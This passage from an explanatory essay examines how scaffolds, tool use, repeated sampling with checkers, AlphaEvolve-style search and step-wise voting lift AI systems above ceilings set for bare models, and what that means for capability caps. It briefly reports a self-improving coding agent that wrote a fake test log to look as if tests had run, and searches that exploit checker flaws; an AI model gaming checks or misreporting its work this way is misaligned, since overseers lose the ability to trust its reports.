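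Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate and more in the general picture. They also do not know how the gains change as models grow or how enhancements combine, so multiplying the rows of the table together would not give a reliable total. The finding that probably holds up best is that teaching a model to use an enhancement typically took less than 1% of its original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Many more people can therefore improve a model than can train one, which is why they suggest a safety buffer below any dangerous level of capability. The estimates describe the models of that time. Developers have since made instruction-following and step-by-step reasoning, which counted as enhancements in 2023, part of ordinary training.

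### Scores with and without tools in 2026

For current models, the simplest evidence is a pair of scores on the same test, one with tools and one without. Developers often report both for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields. R&D World (2026) collected four such pairs from OpenAI's launch materials for GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's system cards. The last column below shows the gain from tools as a share of the questions the model got wrong without them.

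| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 | 13% |

If models were capped at 50% on this exam, measured without tools, Opus 4.8 would narrowly comply and Mythos Preview would not. Yet Opus 4.8 scores 57.9% with tools, slightly more than Mythos Preview scores without them. The cap would still lower what systems can do, since Mythos Preview scores 64.7% with tools, but it would leave them some way above 50%.

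A model's headroom is the gap between what it does alone and what the best system built on it does. These gains measure headroom only roughly. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page on how Anthropic tested Mythos Preview, lists the tools as web search, web page fetching, code execution and the ability to call tools from within a program. The scaffold also compacted the context every 50,000 tokens and let the model continue for up to 3 million tokens, so part of the improvement may come from longer work rather than from tools. The totals also don't show which tool helped with what. A search tool can also find the exam's answers online. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the questions, had another model check the transcripts for leaks, and marked the answer wrong in each confirmed case.

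A strong model needs tools even to begin much practical work, though it can attempt every question on a test of academic knowledge without them. Terminal-Bench, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, requires an agent to operate a computer through typed commands, so a model with no way to run commands would score zero.

### One model in several scaffolds

Scaffolds differ a great deal, and a comparison with and without tools doesn't capture those differences. Gundlach and colleagues measured them with data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records accuracy and cost for 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. Its tests include software engineering, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. The leaderboard typically runs a model on each test in two scaffolds, one built for that test and one for general use. In the general scaffold the model acts only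 by writing Python code, so it searches the web by writing and running a program.

In the strongest cases, switching to the specialised scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a fixed level of AI performance falls about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold saving equals roughly two years of progress. A lower price does not by itself show that the system can do anything new. But it lets a criminal or a company with a fixed budget do about a hundred times as much, and a ceiling that relies on some task being too expensive would not last long.

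Gundlach and colleagues also compared how much of the variation in accuracy models and scaffolds explain. Price and the choice of test together explained about half of it (adjusted R² of 0.519). Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the fit more than adding the identity of the model did. This result depends on how widely scaffolds and models vary in the sample, so it doesn't show that scaffolds matter more in general. All 18 models were frontier models when they came out, and if one had been from 2019, the models would have explained much more of the variation.

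A scaffold that helps one model can hurt another. On ScienceAgentBench, a scaffold in which the model debugs its own work made models more accurate and cheaper to run in every case. On GAIA, a test for general assistants, the specialised scaffold improved some models but made others less accurate, more expensive or both. SWE-agent, a scaffold for software repair, also made some models worse. This variation makes it harder to set a cap on models that allows for scaffolds by adding a fixed number of points. Gundlach and colleagues recommend finding the most a model can do by running it in several scaffolds and taking the best result.

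Every gain is relative to the leaderboard's general scaffold, which already gives the model code execution and search. Compared with a model that has no tools, they write, many of the scaffolds "would look comparatively amazing". The figures therefore understate how far scaffolds can raise a system above a ceiling set for bare models. But if testers measure the ceiling with a decent general scaffold, the figures may be too high, because designers may have fitted the specialised scaffolds so closely to particular tests that they would do worse elsewhere. The data also cover too short a time to show whether scaffolds are improving.

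### Scaffolds that models write for themselves

People designed the scaffolds on that leaderboard, but in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues had a model do it. Their system starts as a simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. The agent reads its own source code and the records of tasks it has failed, then proposes and makes a change to the code. The system tests the new version on a set of coding tasks and adds it to an archive if it still works. The next round can start from any version in the archive, including a mediocre one, so a change that looks useless at first may still lead to a better agent later. The weights of the underlying model, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stay fixed.

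The success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The changes were ordinary ones, such as better tools for viewing and editing files, a check that a repair was in place, and several attempts with a choice between them. The agent still outperformed the starting version when the researchers swapped in other models. One version wrote a fake log that made it look as if the tests had run.

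This experiment is close to what would happen under a ceiling on models, because the model stayed the same while the success rate on real faults rose to two and a half times its initial 20%. However, Anthropic had already reported 49% for the same model, on a closely related set of tasks, with a scaffold that its own engineers wrote. The machine had therefore roughly caught up with human designers, and its gain mostly reflects how poor the first scaffold was.

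Later versions of the idea design agents at least as well as people do. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025), Wang, Piękos and colleagues choose which agent to build on by the success of its descendants instead of its own score. They developed an agent this way with the small model GPT-5 mini, then ran it with the larger GPT-5. On SWE-bench Lite, it matched the best officially checked results of human-designed agents. Such a search needs many runs and a reliable score but no team of specialists, so an operator with spare computing power could leave it running. Both experiments ended near the level that good engineers had reached, so neither shows how far the gains would continue.

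### Whether better models still need scaffolds

Scaffolds may be temporary if strong enough models can do without them, and some evidence suggests this. Developers used to prompt models to reason step by step, and now they train models to do it. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic advises developers to drop the checking instructions they wrote for earlier models, because these make Opus 5 check its work too much. Opus 5 also delegates parts of a job to copies of itself without being told to. On Humanity's Last Exam, tools improve Mythos 5's score less than they improve the scores of the weaker models in the table, and its score with tools is no better than Mythos Preview's.

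In most of these cases, the scaffolding that has become unnecessary is advice, such as telling the model to plan, reflect or check again. A better model already has the judgement that this advice replaces. But it still needs access to tools and data, because no amount of training can tell a model what is in a shop's order database this morning or let it run a test suite that it cannot reach. Some gains from access even grow with the model, since Davidson and colleagues noted that enhancements often start to work only once a model is large enough to use them. The exam results fit this distinction between advice and access, because a better model knows more of what a search would have found but still lacks private and new information.

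The industry still treats scaffolds as important. The Decoder reports on an index of coding agents that ranks pairs of a model and a scaffold instead of models alone, with Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex tied for first place. Gundlach and colleagues also think scaffolds are more likely to keep or gain importance than to lose it, though they offer this only as a personal view. They speculate that large developers may pull further ahead of small ones by training a model inside its own scaffold and adjusting each to suit the other. Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code in their data, but the researchers could not show that such training and adjustment were the reason.

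The prediction is about models that keep getting better, and a ceiling would stop that. Under a ceiling, the model would stay as it was when a regulator approved it, including any weaknesses that a scaffold can make up for, while engineers and automated searches kept improving the software around it.

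## Many attempts and a reliable checker

The cheapest way to get more out of a model that never changes is to run it again. Suppose the shop's model repairs a certain fault correctly in 1% of its attempts. A programmer who asks once will almost certainly get a bad repair, but a scaffold can request 300 repairs, run the test suite on each and keep one that passes. Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. An attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

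1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1% and k = 300, the chance of at least one good repair is about 95%. The model alone is far below a 50% ceiling on this task, but a system that runs it repeatedly and tests each repair is far above that ceiling, as long as the test suite reliably picks out the good repairs. Attempts by one model share its blind spots, but for any single task p already reflects them.

If p is zero, the formula gives zero for any k. For a small p above zero, a 95% chance of success takes about 3/p attempts, so a success rate of 0.01% means about 30,000 attempts. A cap that makes a model a hundred times less likely to succeed therefore makes success about a hundred times more expensive. That may stop a criminal with a small budget, but a large company or a government could pay. Language models give almost every possible text some tiny probability, so p is seldom exactly zero, but if p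 is one in 10⁵⁰, no budget could cover enough attempts.

The same arithmetic applies to testing the model. Ten failures in ten attempts rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above 26%. Showing that the success rate per attempt, p, is below 1% takes about 300 attempts with no successes. Even then, if p is just under 1%, an operator who makes 3,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once. To find out what an operator could do, testers need to run about as many attempts as the operator would, or find another way to estimate p.

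*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) sampled 10,000 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems. For many of the problems, correct answers appeared but were rare. A majority vote succeeds only if the correct answer is the most common one, whereas a reliable checker can pick it out even if it appears just once.

### When the checker passes wrong answers

Now suppose that the test suite passes every good repair but also 1% of the bad ones. Of 10,000 attempts at p = 1%, about 100 are right and 9,900 wrong, and 99 of the wrong ones pass. The system accepts 199 repairs, of which about half are right. With a million attempts it accepts 19,900, and about half of those are right too. More attempts make it more certain that the system will accept something, but they do nothing for the chance that what it accepts is correct. If f is the share of wrong answers that the checker passes, the share of accepted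 answers that are right is

p / (p + f(1 − p))

and k does not appear in it. The table gives this share for a mediocre checker and a good one.

| Success rate per attempt (p) | Checker passes 1% of wrong answers | Checker passes 0.01% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 50% |

A checker is useful only if f is well below p, so harder tasks need better checkers. A cap that lowers p therefore raises both the number of attempts needed and the standard that the checker must meet. With a perfect checker, only the number of attempts matters, and the system's limit depends on whether p is above zero and how much the operator can spend. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) likewise concludes that any false positives limit the accuracy that repeated sampling can reach. Its experiments covered only coding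 tasks, but the argument holds in any field.

The opposite error, rejecting a right answer, does much less harm. A checker that rejects half of all good repairs doubles the number of attempts needed. A strict checker is therefore better than a lenient one when successes are rare, but checkers that are themselves language models tend to be lenient. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such checkers, cites one that passed 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on a set of mathematics problems. At those rates, on a task with p = 1%, only about 2.5% of the answers it accepted would be right. The review also cites a stricter checker, AceMath-7B-RM, which rejected 39.2% of right answers but passed only 2.0% of wrong ones. At those rates, about 23% of the answers it accepted on the same task would be right.

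Those rates were measured on ordinary answers, but a system that searches hard may produce unusual ones. It keeps whatever passes, which can include wrong answers that exploit a flaw in the checker. *Checking the Checkers* found that answers consisting of a single symbol or a generic opening phrase raised the average false-positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, but only 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. Larger judges were not reliably safer. Current models are probably harder to fool, but the coding agent that wrote a fake test log in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment found a similar shortcut.

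### Keeping the best attempt so far

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, gives each attempt a score instead of a pass or fail. It suits problems where one program can produce a solution and another can measure how good it is, such as placing circles in a square to maximize the sum of their radii. A person first writes a description of the problem, a simple initial program that solves it badly, and an evaluator. In the circle problem, the evaluator would run a candidate program, check that no circles overlap, and add up the radii.

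The system then repeats one cycle. It picks some of the better programs from a population, and a language model, the generator, proposes changes to their code, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes. The system compiles and runs each new program, and the evaluator scores it. Only the top-ranked correct programs go back into the population, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). To keep one early high-scoring program from crowding out the others, AlphaEvolve can evolve several populations separately or keep the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one.

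Because each attempt builds on earlier successes, the attempts are not independent, and the search is far more powerful than the formula suggests. Suppose the best solution needs five improvements to the initial program, and the model finds each one in 1% of attempts once the previous ones are in place. A single attempt has a one in ten billion chance of finding all five. A system that keeps each improvement needs about 100 attempts for each, or 500 in total. So a model alone can have almost no chance of completing a task that a system built on it completes in an afternoon. But this works only if every improvement raises the evaluator's score. If the first four have no effect on the score, the system has no basis for keeping them.

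Novikov and colleagues used their system AlphaEvolve to find a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. A computer can check such a method exactly by multiplying out the algebra. The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) also lists AlphaEvolve's improvements to data-centre scheduling, circuit design and compiler-generated code. Other researchers have used AlphaEvolve to prove new results on how hard it is to approximate the shortest round trip through a set of cities.

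People did much of the work in at least some of these projects. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scoring methods led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. If a score leaves out a requirement, the search may produce programs that ignore it, and the experts often learned what they had left out only by watching the search. The search loop is easier to copy. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source version that can run on models with public weights, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. An operator therefore doesn't need Google's software to run this kind of search, but does need a problem it can score.

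### A model that marks its own proofs

Most problems have no evaluator as exact as AlphaEvolve's, so the obvious substitute is to call the model again to check its answer. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) tested this on the International Mathematical Olympiad, in which the world's best school students write full proofs for six new problems. Huang and Yang switched off web search, code execution and all other tools, so the system could only make repeated calls to one model.

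The model first writes a solution, with instructions to value rigour over reaching an answer. Huang and Yang looked at some of these drafts and found them poor. One reason was that Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models they used, could reason for at most 32,768 tokens per response, which is too few for a typical Olympiad problem. The second call therefore gives the model more tokens to review and improve its draft.

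In the third step, the same model checks the proof. It is given a new prompt to grade strictly, go through the proof step by step and report problems without fixing them. It must sort the problems into critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where a claim may be true but the proof doesn't establish it. An optional further call removes mistaken complaints. The model then revises the solution using the report, and the checking starts again. The pipeline accepts a solution only if it passes five checks, and rejects it if serious problems keep appearing. Several runs can proceed in parallel.

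| Model | Alone, best of 32 solutions | In the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 5 of 6 problems |
| Grok-4 | 21.4% | 5 of 6 problems |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 5 of 6 problems |

The scores in the middle column come from MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics competitions. MathArena let each model write 32 solutions to every problem and choose the most promising one for human graders, so these scores already reflect many attempts. When a model got a problem wrong, either none of its 32 solutions was right or it failed to choose one that was. The pipeline could help in both cases because it repairs solutions as well as selecting them.

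It is uncertain how much of the gain comes from checking, because Huang and Yang did not compare the two methods with equal computation, and the pipeline clearly used more per solution. MathArena's own run of the pipeline is better evidence than the published proofs that Huang and Yang offer for the Olympiad result. On the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students, held after the code became public, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% alone and 94.5% in the pipeline. Those scores would have ranked 92nd and third among 434 human contestants.

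A model can correct proofs that it could not write properly in the first place, because finding a false step in a written argument is often easier than finding the argument. The checks need not be individually reliable if their errors are independent. A checker that passes a faulty proof 30% of the time would then pass it five times in a row only 0.24% of the time. However, an error that the model cannot detect at all passes every check, and a model that checks its own work is more likely than most checkers to have that problem. Huang and Yang report that their checker seldom missed critical errors, but this is an impression from long use, and they did not measure its error rate.

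The same experiment also includes examples where p was low and where it was close to zero. In an early version, the researchers gave Gemini general hints to try induction on one of the first two problems and analytic geometry on the other. They later obtained solutions without the hints by using more computation. But all three models failed on the sixth problem, which is about covering a large grid with tiles. Gemini's attempted proof wrongly assumed that every tile lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of certain uncovered squares.

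Later systems train the checker as carefully as the solver. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) lists two of them, DeepSeekMath-V2 and Aletheia. DeepSeekMath-V2 has one model that checks proofs and another that checks the first model's work. Aletheia, a research agent with separate parts for writing, checking and revising, extended the method from Olympiad problems to research mathematics.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

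The largest published search of this kind is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for an answer to whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, a breakdown in which speeds grow without bound in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that it can. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward, stretches and speeds up until it becomes singular, although its total energy stays finite.

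OpenAI had been training a new internal model, "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the institute's prize problems, and they decided to try the model on all the open ones. They divided agents into groups whose members could message one another, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The official problem comes in several versions, some asking for a proof that the flow stays smooth and others for a proof that it can break down. The researchers assigned these to separate groups.

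They also gave the agents easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid. Nearly 100 agents solved that one in about 50 hours, and their solution needed no outside force on the fluid. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It encouraged the groups to explore different approaches. Later, it used its coding agent Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. When training produced a better version of the model, OpenAI switched the agents to it.

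The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. It reached its solution on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents had started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing and verifying the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. The work on Navier–Stokes used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The programmer Simon Willison priced the 300 billion tokens that the agents used on all the problems at $15 million, at GPT-6 Astra's public rates. At those rates, the Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million, which fits Bubeck's estimate.

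According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up the proof after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been using on a related problem. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but that it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

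The formula for repeated attempts fits this case badly because the 10,000 agents shared partial results, and people chose the problem, moved resources to it and arranged the exchange of ideas. The agents could also build on published mathematics. Quanta Magazine traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had already constructed singularities, but with forces that were not smooth enough to meet the conditions of the prize. According to OpenAI, Lean was used only at the end, so during the search the agents must have relied mostly on their own judgement and on running code to decide which ideas to pursue. Lean made the final answer trustworthy because it accepts practically no invalid proofs, and a cap on models would not affect it. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians wanted to prove.

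### One prompt and one agent

A month later, the same internal model produced hundreds of results with almost no orchestration. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts about 372 open problems. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computation as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates this at 1 to 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000. On that estimate, the Navier–Stokes proof took between 6,500 and 130,000 times as many tokens as an average October result.

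The October results had weaker checks. Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of them. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. Another 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. This is a low error rate, but nobody could have found every error in a day, and at the time no one had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

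The model produced results on about 9% of the problems it received, but an operator can't infer from that figure what more attempts would achieve. If the model had a 9% chance on every problem, ten attempts at each would yield results on about 61% of them. If it were certain to succeed on 9% of the problems and unable to solve the rest, the extra attempts would add nothing. The actual gain is presumably somewhere in between, and an operator could measure it only by running the model repeatedly on the same problems.

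OpenAI's two releases also make it harder to attribute the Navier–Stokes proof to the use of 10,000 agents. A strong enough model solves many open problems alone, so a single agent with a budget of 130 billion tokens might have solved this one too, perhaps much more slowly. OpenAI's account reports no run of one agent with the same budget. The model also improved partway through, so even the gain over the first days of the search has more than one possible cause. The Navier–Stokes case is therefore strong evidence that such a system can solve a very hard problem, but weak evidence that it can do what its component model could not.

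A bigger gap in the evidence about caps is that none of these systems used a capped model. Huang and Yang used three of the leading models of 2025, and OpenAI used one stronger than anything it had released. A model capped at a lower level might solve the same problems with more attempts, or its p on them might be so small that no practical number of attempts would be enough. Researchers could test this by taking a weaker model that fails on a set of problems with exact checkers, letting it make 100 and then 10,000 attempts at each, and comparing the results with one long run that uses the same number of tokens. CodeEvolve comes nearest to such a test because it can use open-weight models, but its benchmarks reward better scores on optimisation problems, which falls far short of proving a theorem that has defeated experts for decades.

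### Where no quick test exists

Even in mathematics, a proof in ordinary language has no exact checker until someone translates it into a formal language. In February 2026 OpenAI published attempts at the ten research problems of a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *first proof submissions* (2026) explains that the company initially believed its attempt at the second problem was likely correct, and decided it was wrong only after the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. Sampling more proofs would not have helped much, because the difficulty was in telling correct proofs from incorrect ones.

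Software is in between. A program either runs or crashes, but a test suite tries only some of the possible inputs, so a repair can pass every test and still be wrong. *Large Language Monkeys* points out that such tests treat the code as a black box and are less comprehensive than a proof checker. An operator can lower f by adding more tests, but each must be written by a person or model that knows what the program should do.

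Economic theory has proofs too, but researchers seldom formalise them. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a method in which one AI system proposes results and a second tries to refute them. The second system raised false alarms that a person had to sort through. It would be more dangerous if both systems accepted a flawed intermediate result, because the rest of the procedure would not catch it. Some of the study's numerical checks also used only one set of random numbers, so they might have confirmed a claim by luck.

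In laboratory science, experiments are a reliable but slow checker. If each proposed compound has a 1% chance of working, a 95% chance of at least one success takes 300 experiments, or nearly six years at one a week in a single laboratory. A computer simulation could screen candidates faster, but its errors would limit the result, as with any faulty checker. In hacking, by contrast, an attack on software either works or fails, and an attacker can often try it thousands of times on a private copy before anyone notices. The same cap on a model's success rate would therefore probably restrain a system much less in hacking than in developing a new chemical weapon, where every test uses materials and time and risks discovery.

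Some qualities have no agreed test. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) gives creative work and ethical questions as examples in which correctness is less clear-cut. How much a proof teaches people is another such quality. Lean can reject an invalid proof, but it cannot rank valid proofs by how much people would learn from them. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians say they believe the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof but have so far learned very little from it.

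Strategy is harder still, because the outcome arrives late and only once. A model can write 300 plans for a product launch overnight, but someone has to choose one before knowing how any of them would turn out. A judge who finds most confident-sounding plans convincing has a high f.

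## Splitting a long task into small steps

Repeated attempts help little on a task so long that the model almost never finishes it without a mistake, even when every part is easy. Suppose the shop wants to work through 1,000 old notes on a customer's account, such as "refund half of May unless already credited", and keep a running balance. Each balance depends on the one before, so one mistake makes the final balance wrong. If the model handles each note correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it reaches the right final balance with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. The shop would need about 70,000 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one correct run, and no test suite could identify that run. A scaffold can avoid the problem by giving the model one note at a time and correcting errors before they reach the next step.

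### Voting at every step

The simplest correction is to ask three times at each step and take the majority. If p is the chance that one answer is right, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If p is 99%, this is about 99.97%, so the error rate per step falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 3,400. The chance of completing 100 steps without an error rises from 37% to 97%, and the chance for 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% to 74%.

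A better rule is to keep asking until one answer leads every other by k votes. In the worst case, where all the wrong answers agree with one another, the right answer wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

| Steps | One answer per step | Majority of three | First answer to lead by three | First answer to lead by four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 97% | 99.99% | above 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 74% | 99.9% | above 99.99% |
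| 1,048,575 | practically zero | practically zero | 34% | 99% |

At this accuracy, sampling until one answer leads by three votes takes about 3.06 answers per step on average. That is barely more than the three used in a majority vote of three, because only steps where the answers disagree need extra calls.

But if the model is right only 40% of the time at some step and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%, requiring a lead of three votes selects the right answer only 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten only 2%. The method therefore needs steps where the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one.

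The idea is older than language models. In January 1952, the mathematician John von Neumann lectured at Caltech on how to build a reliable machine from parts that sometimes fail. The lectures were published as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, 1956). His machines were circuits of simple logic gates, each of which gives a wrong output with some probability. Enough redundancy can drive the error of the whole circuit towards zero, according to the summary in *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms* (Leverentz and Thomas, 2018). Gács (1986) points out that anything such a machine stores decays during the computation, so the machine must keep restoring it. Voting restores the shop's running balance in the same way.

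The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch says in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with the result because it required better neurons than he could expect in a real brain. Reliability is easier to achieve in a scaffold, which counts votes with ordinary software that practically never miscounts, whereas the parts that take the vote in von Neumann's circuits are also unreliable.

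### A million moves without an error

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the task. Researchers at Apple found that the leading reasoning models of 2025 usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks, which takes at most 63 moves, but failed completely with larger stacks.

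In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a much weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. GPT-4.1 mini is small and does no long reasoning before it answers. Each call covered one move. The prompt gave the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model had to return the next move and the new position. The software then put that position into the next prompt, so the model never had to process a long history.

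Their system, MAKER, accepted the first answer to lead by three votes. It also discarded any answer that ran past 750 tokens or came in the wrong format, because these were signs of confusion. About 10% of very long answers were wrong, compared with roughly 0.1% of shorter ones. In an earlier trial, the researchers had run the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and no move was wrong in both runs, which suggested that its errors were close to independent. In the full run, however, one move needed 18 votes because some answers made the same mistake. They read a peg's list of disks from the wrong end and took the bottom disk for the top one. The right answer still won every vote, so the run finished without an error.

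With at least three answers per move, the run needed more than three million calls. Even the shortest answer in the first round of voting had 256 tokens, which puts the total at 800 million or more. If c is the cost of one answer and s the number of steps, the expected cost is approximately

c × s × k / (2p − 1)

The lead k needed for a fixed chance of overall success grows with the logarithm of s, so a task ten times longer costs only a little more than ten times as much. If each call instead made 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy, a vote would count only when its whole sequence of 1,000 matched another, and by the same analysis the cost for a given k would be about 23,000 times higher. Meyerson and colleagues also used the formula to choose a model. Some reasoning models made fewer errors per move, but GPT-4.1 mini would, by their calculation, save thousands of dollars over the other commercial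 models they considered.

### Who supplied the plan

Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the division into single moves and the strategy. They told the model to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved that disk, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left it alone. These instructions leave one right answer at every step. The researchers did this to separate carrying out a plan from the insight needed to make one. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary from the company whose laboratory led the work, likewise describes the achievement as carrying out a known plan.

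The model might have managed without being given the strategy, since language models most often suggest the same one on their own. But the Tower of Hanoi is a famous puzzle with a published solution, so recalling the strategy takes little insight. An operator with code execution would also simply write a short program to print all million moves. Voting is more useful for work like the shop's notes, where each step requires some reading and judgement that is hard to program.

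The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a system can complete much longer tasks than its component model can alone, but almost no evidence that it can complete harder ones. This is already a problem for a ceiling, because a rule limiting the length of task a model can complete alone would barely restrain a system in any field where people already know how to divide the work. Meyerson and colleagues consider extreme division safer than building ever larger models, because small models with one narrow job each are easier to confine and audit, but it would also let a system exceed a ceiling placed on individual models.

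They also tried a version in which the model works out how to split the problem. Some calls propose a way to split it into two simpler problems and combine the answers, other calls vote on the proposals, and the process repeats on each part down to a fixed depth. With GPT-4.1 mini in every role and enough votes, this system solved all the test multiplications of two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers, well above the model alone. This is a small step towards automatic planning, since children already learn at school how to break multiplication into steps.

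### Why a single long run goes wrong

The figure of 0.004% assumed that every step is equally risky. On that assumption, the number of steps that a model can complete with probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a 69-step task without error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this calculation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that tests made of short questions hide large differences in how long a task models can complete. A cap based on such a test would treat these two models as nearly equal.

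In an experiment with real models, each one received a dictionary that assigned numbers to many five-letter words. At every turn, the model was given one word and had to add its number to a running total, so it needed neither a plan nor outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best one, Qwen3-32B, got fewer than half of its runs right by turn 15.

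Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on, partly because the models' earlier mistakes stayed in their context. When the researchers edited the history to contain more errors, the models made more errors at turn 100, and larger models were no less prone to this. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when the entire history was wrong. Removing old turns from the context helped the other models, and MAKER does essentially this by starting every step afresh.

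Voting gave Sinha and colleagues only marginal gains, though it had worked well in MAKER, probably because all the votes were based on the same long history and contained the same mistakes. The best reasoning models needed less help. When asked to add up many words in a single response, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. If the error rate is constant, that is about one error in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 2,000 for Sonnet 4. Newer models presumably do better, so splitting a task this finely may soon matter mainly for weak models, which are the ones a cap would leave in use.

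Two papers also reject a constant error rate. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, finds that long runs fail faster than such a rate predicts, possibly because agents seldom notice and undo early errors. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) studied repetitive tasks such as addition and list reversal, using about 200,000 prompts. They explain most of their data with two quantities, a noise rate per token and the number of plausible wrong answers. In their formula, accuracy stays near 100% for short tasks and then drops, but for very long tasks it declines more slowly than a constant error rate implies. The formula failed completely on one example. Calculations that assume a constant error rate are therefore only a rough guide to a single long run. They should be more accurate when a scaffold isolates each step and the steps are about equally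 hard.

### Steps that most votes get wrong

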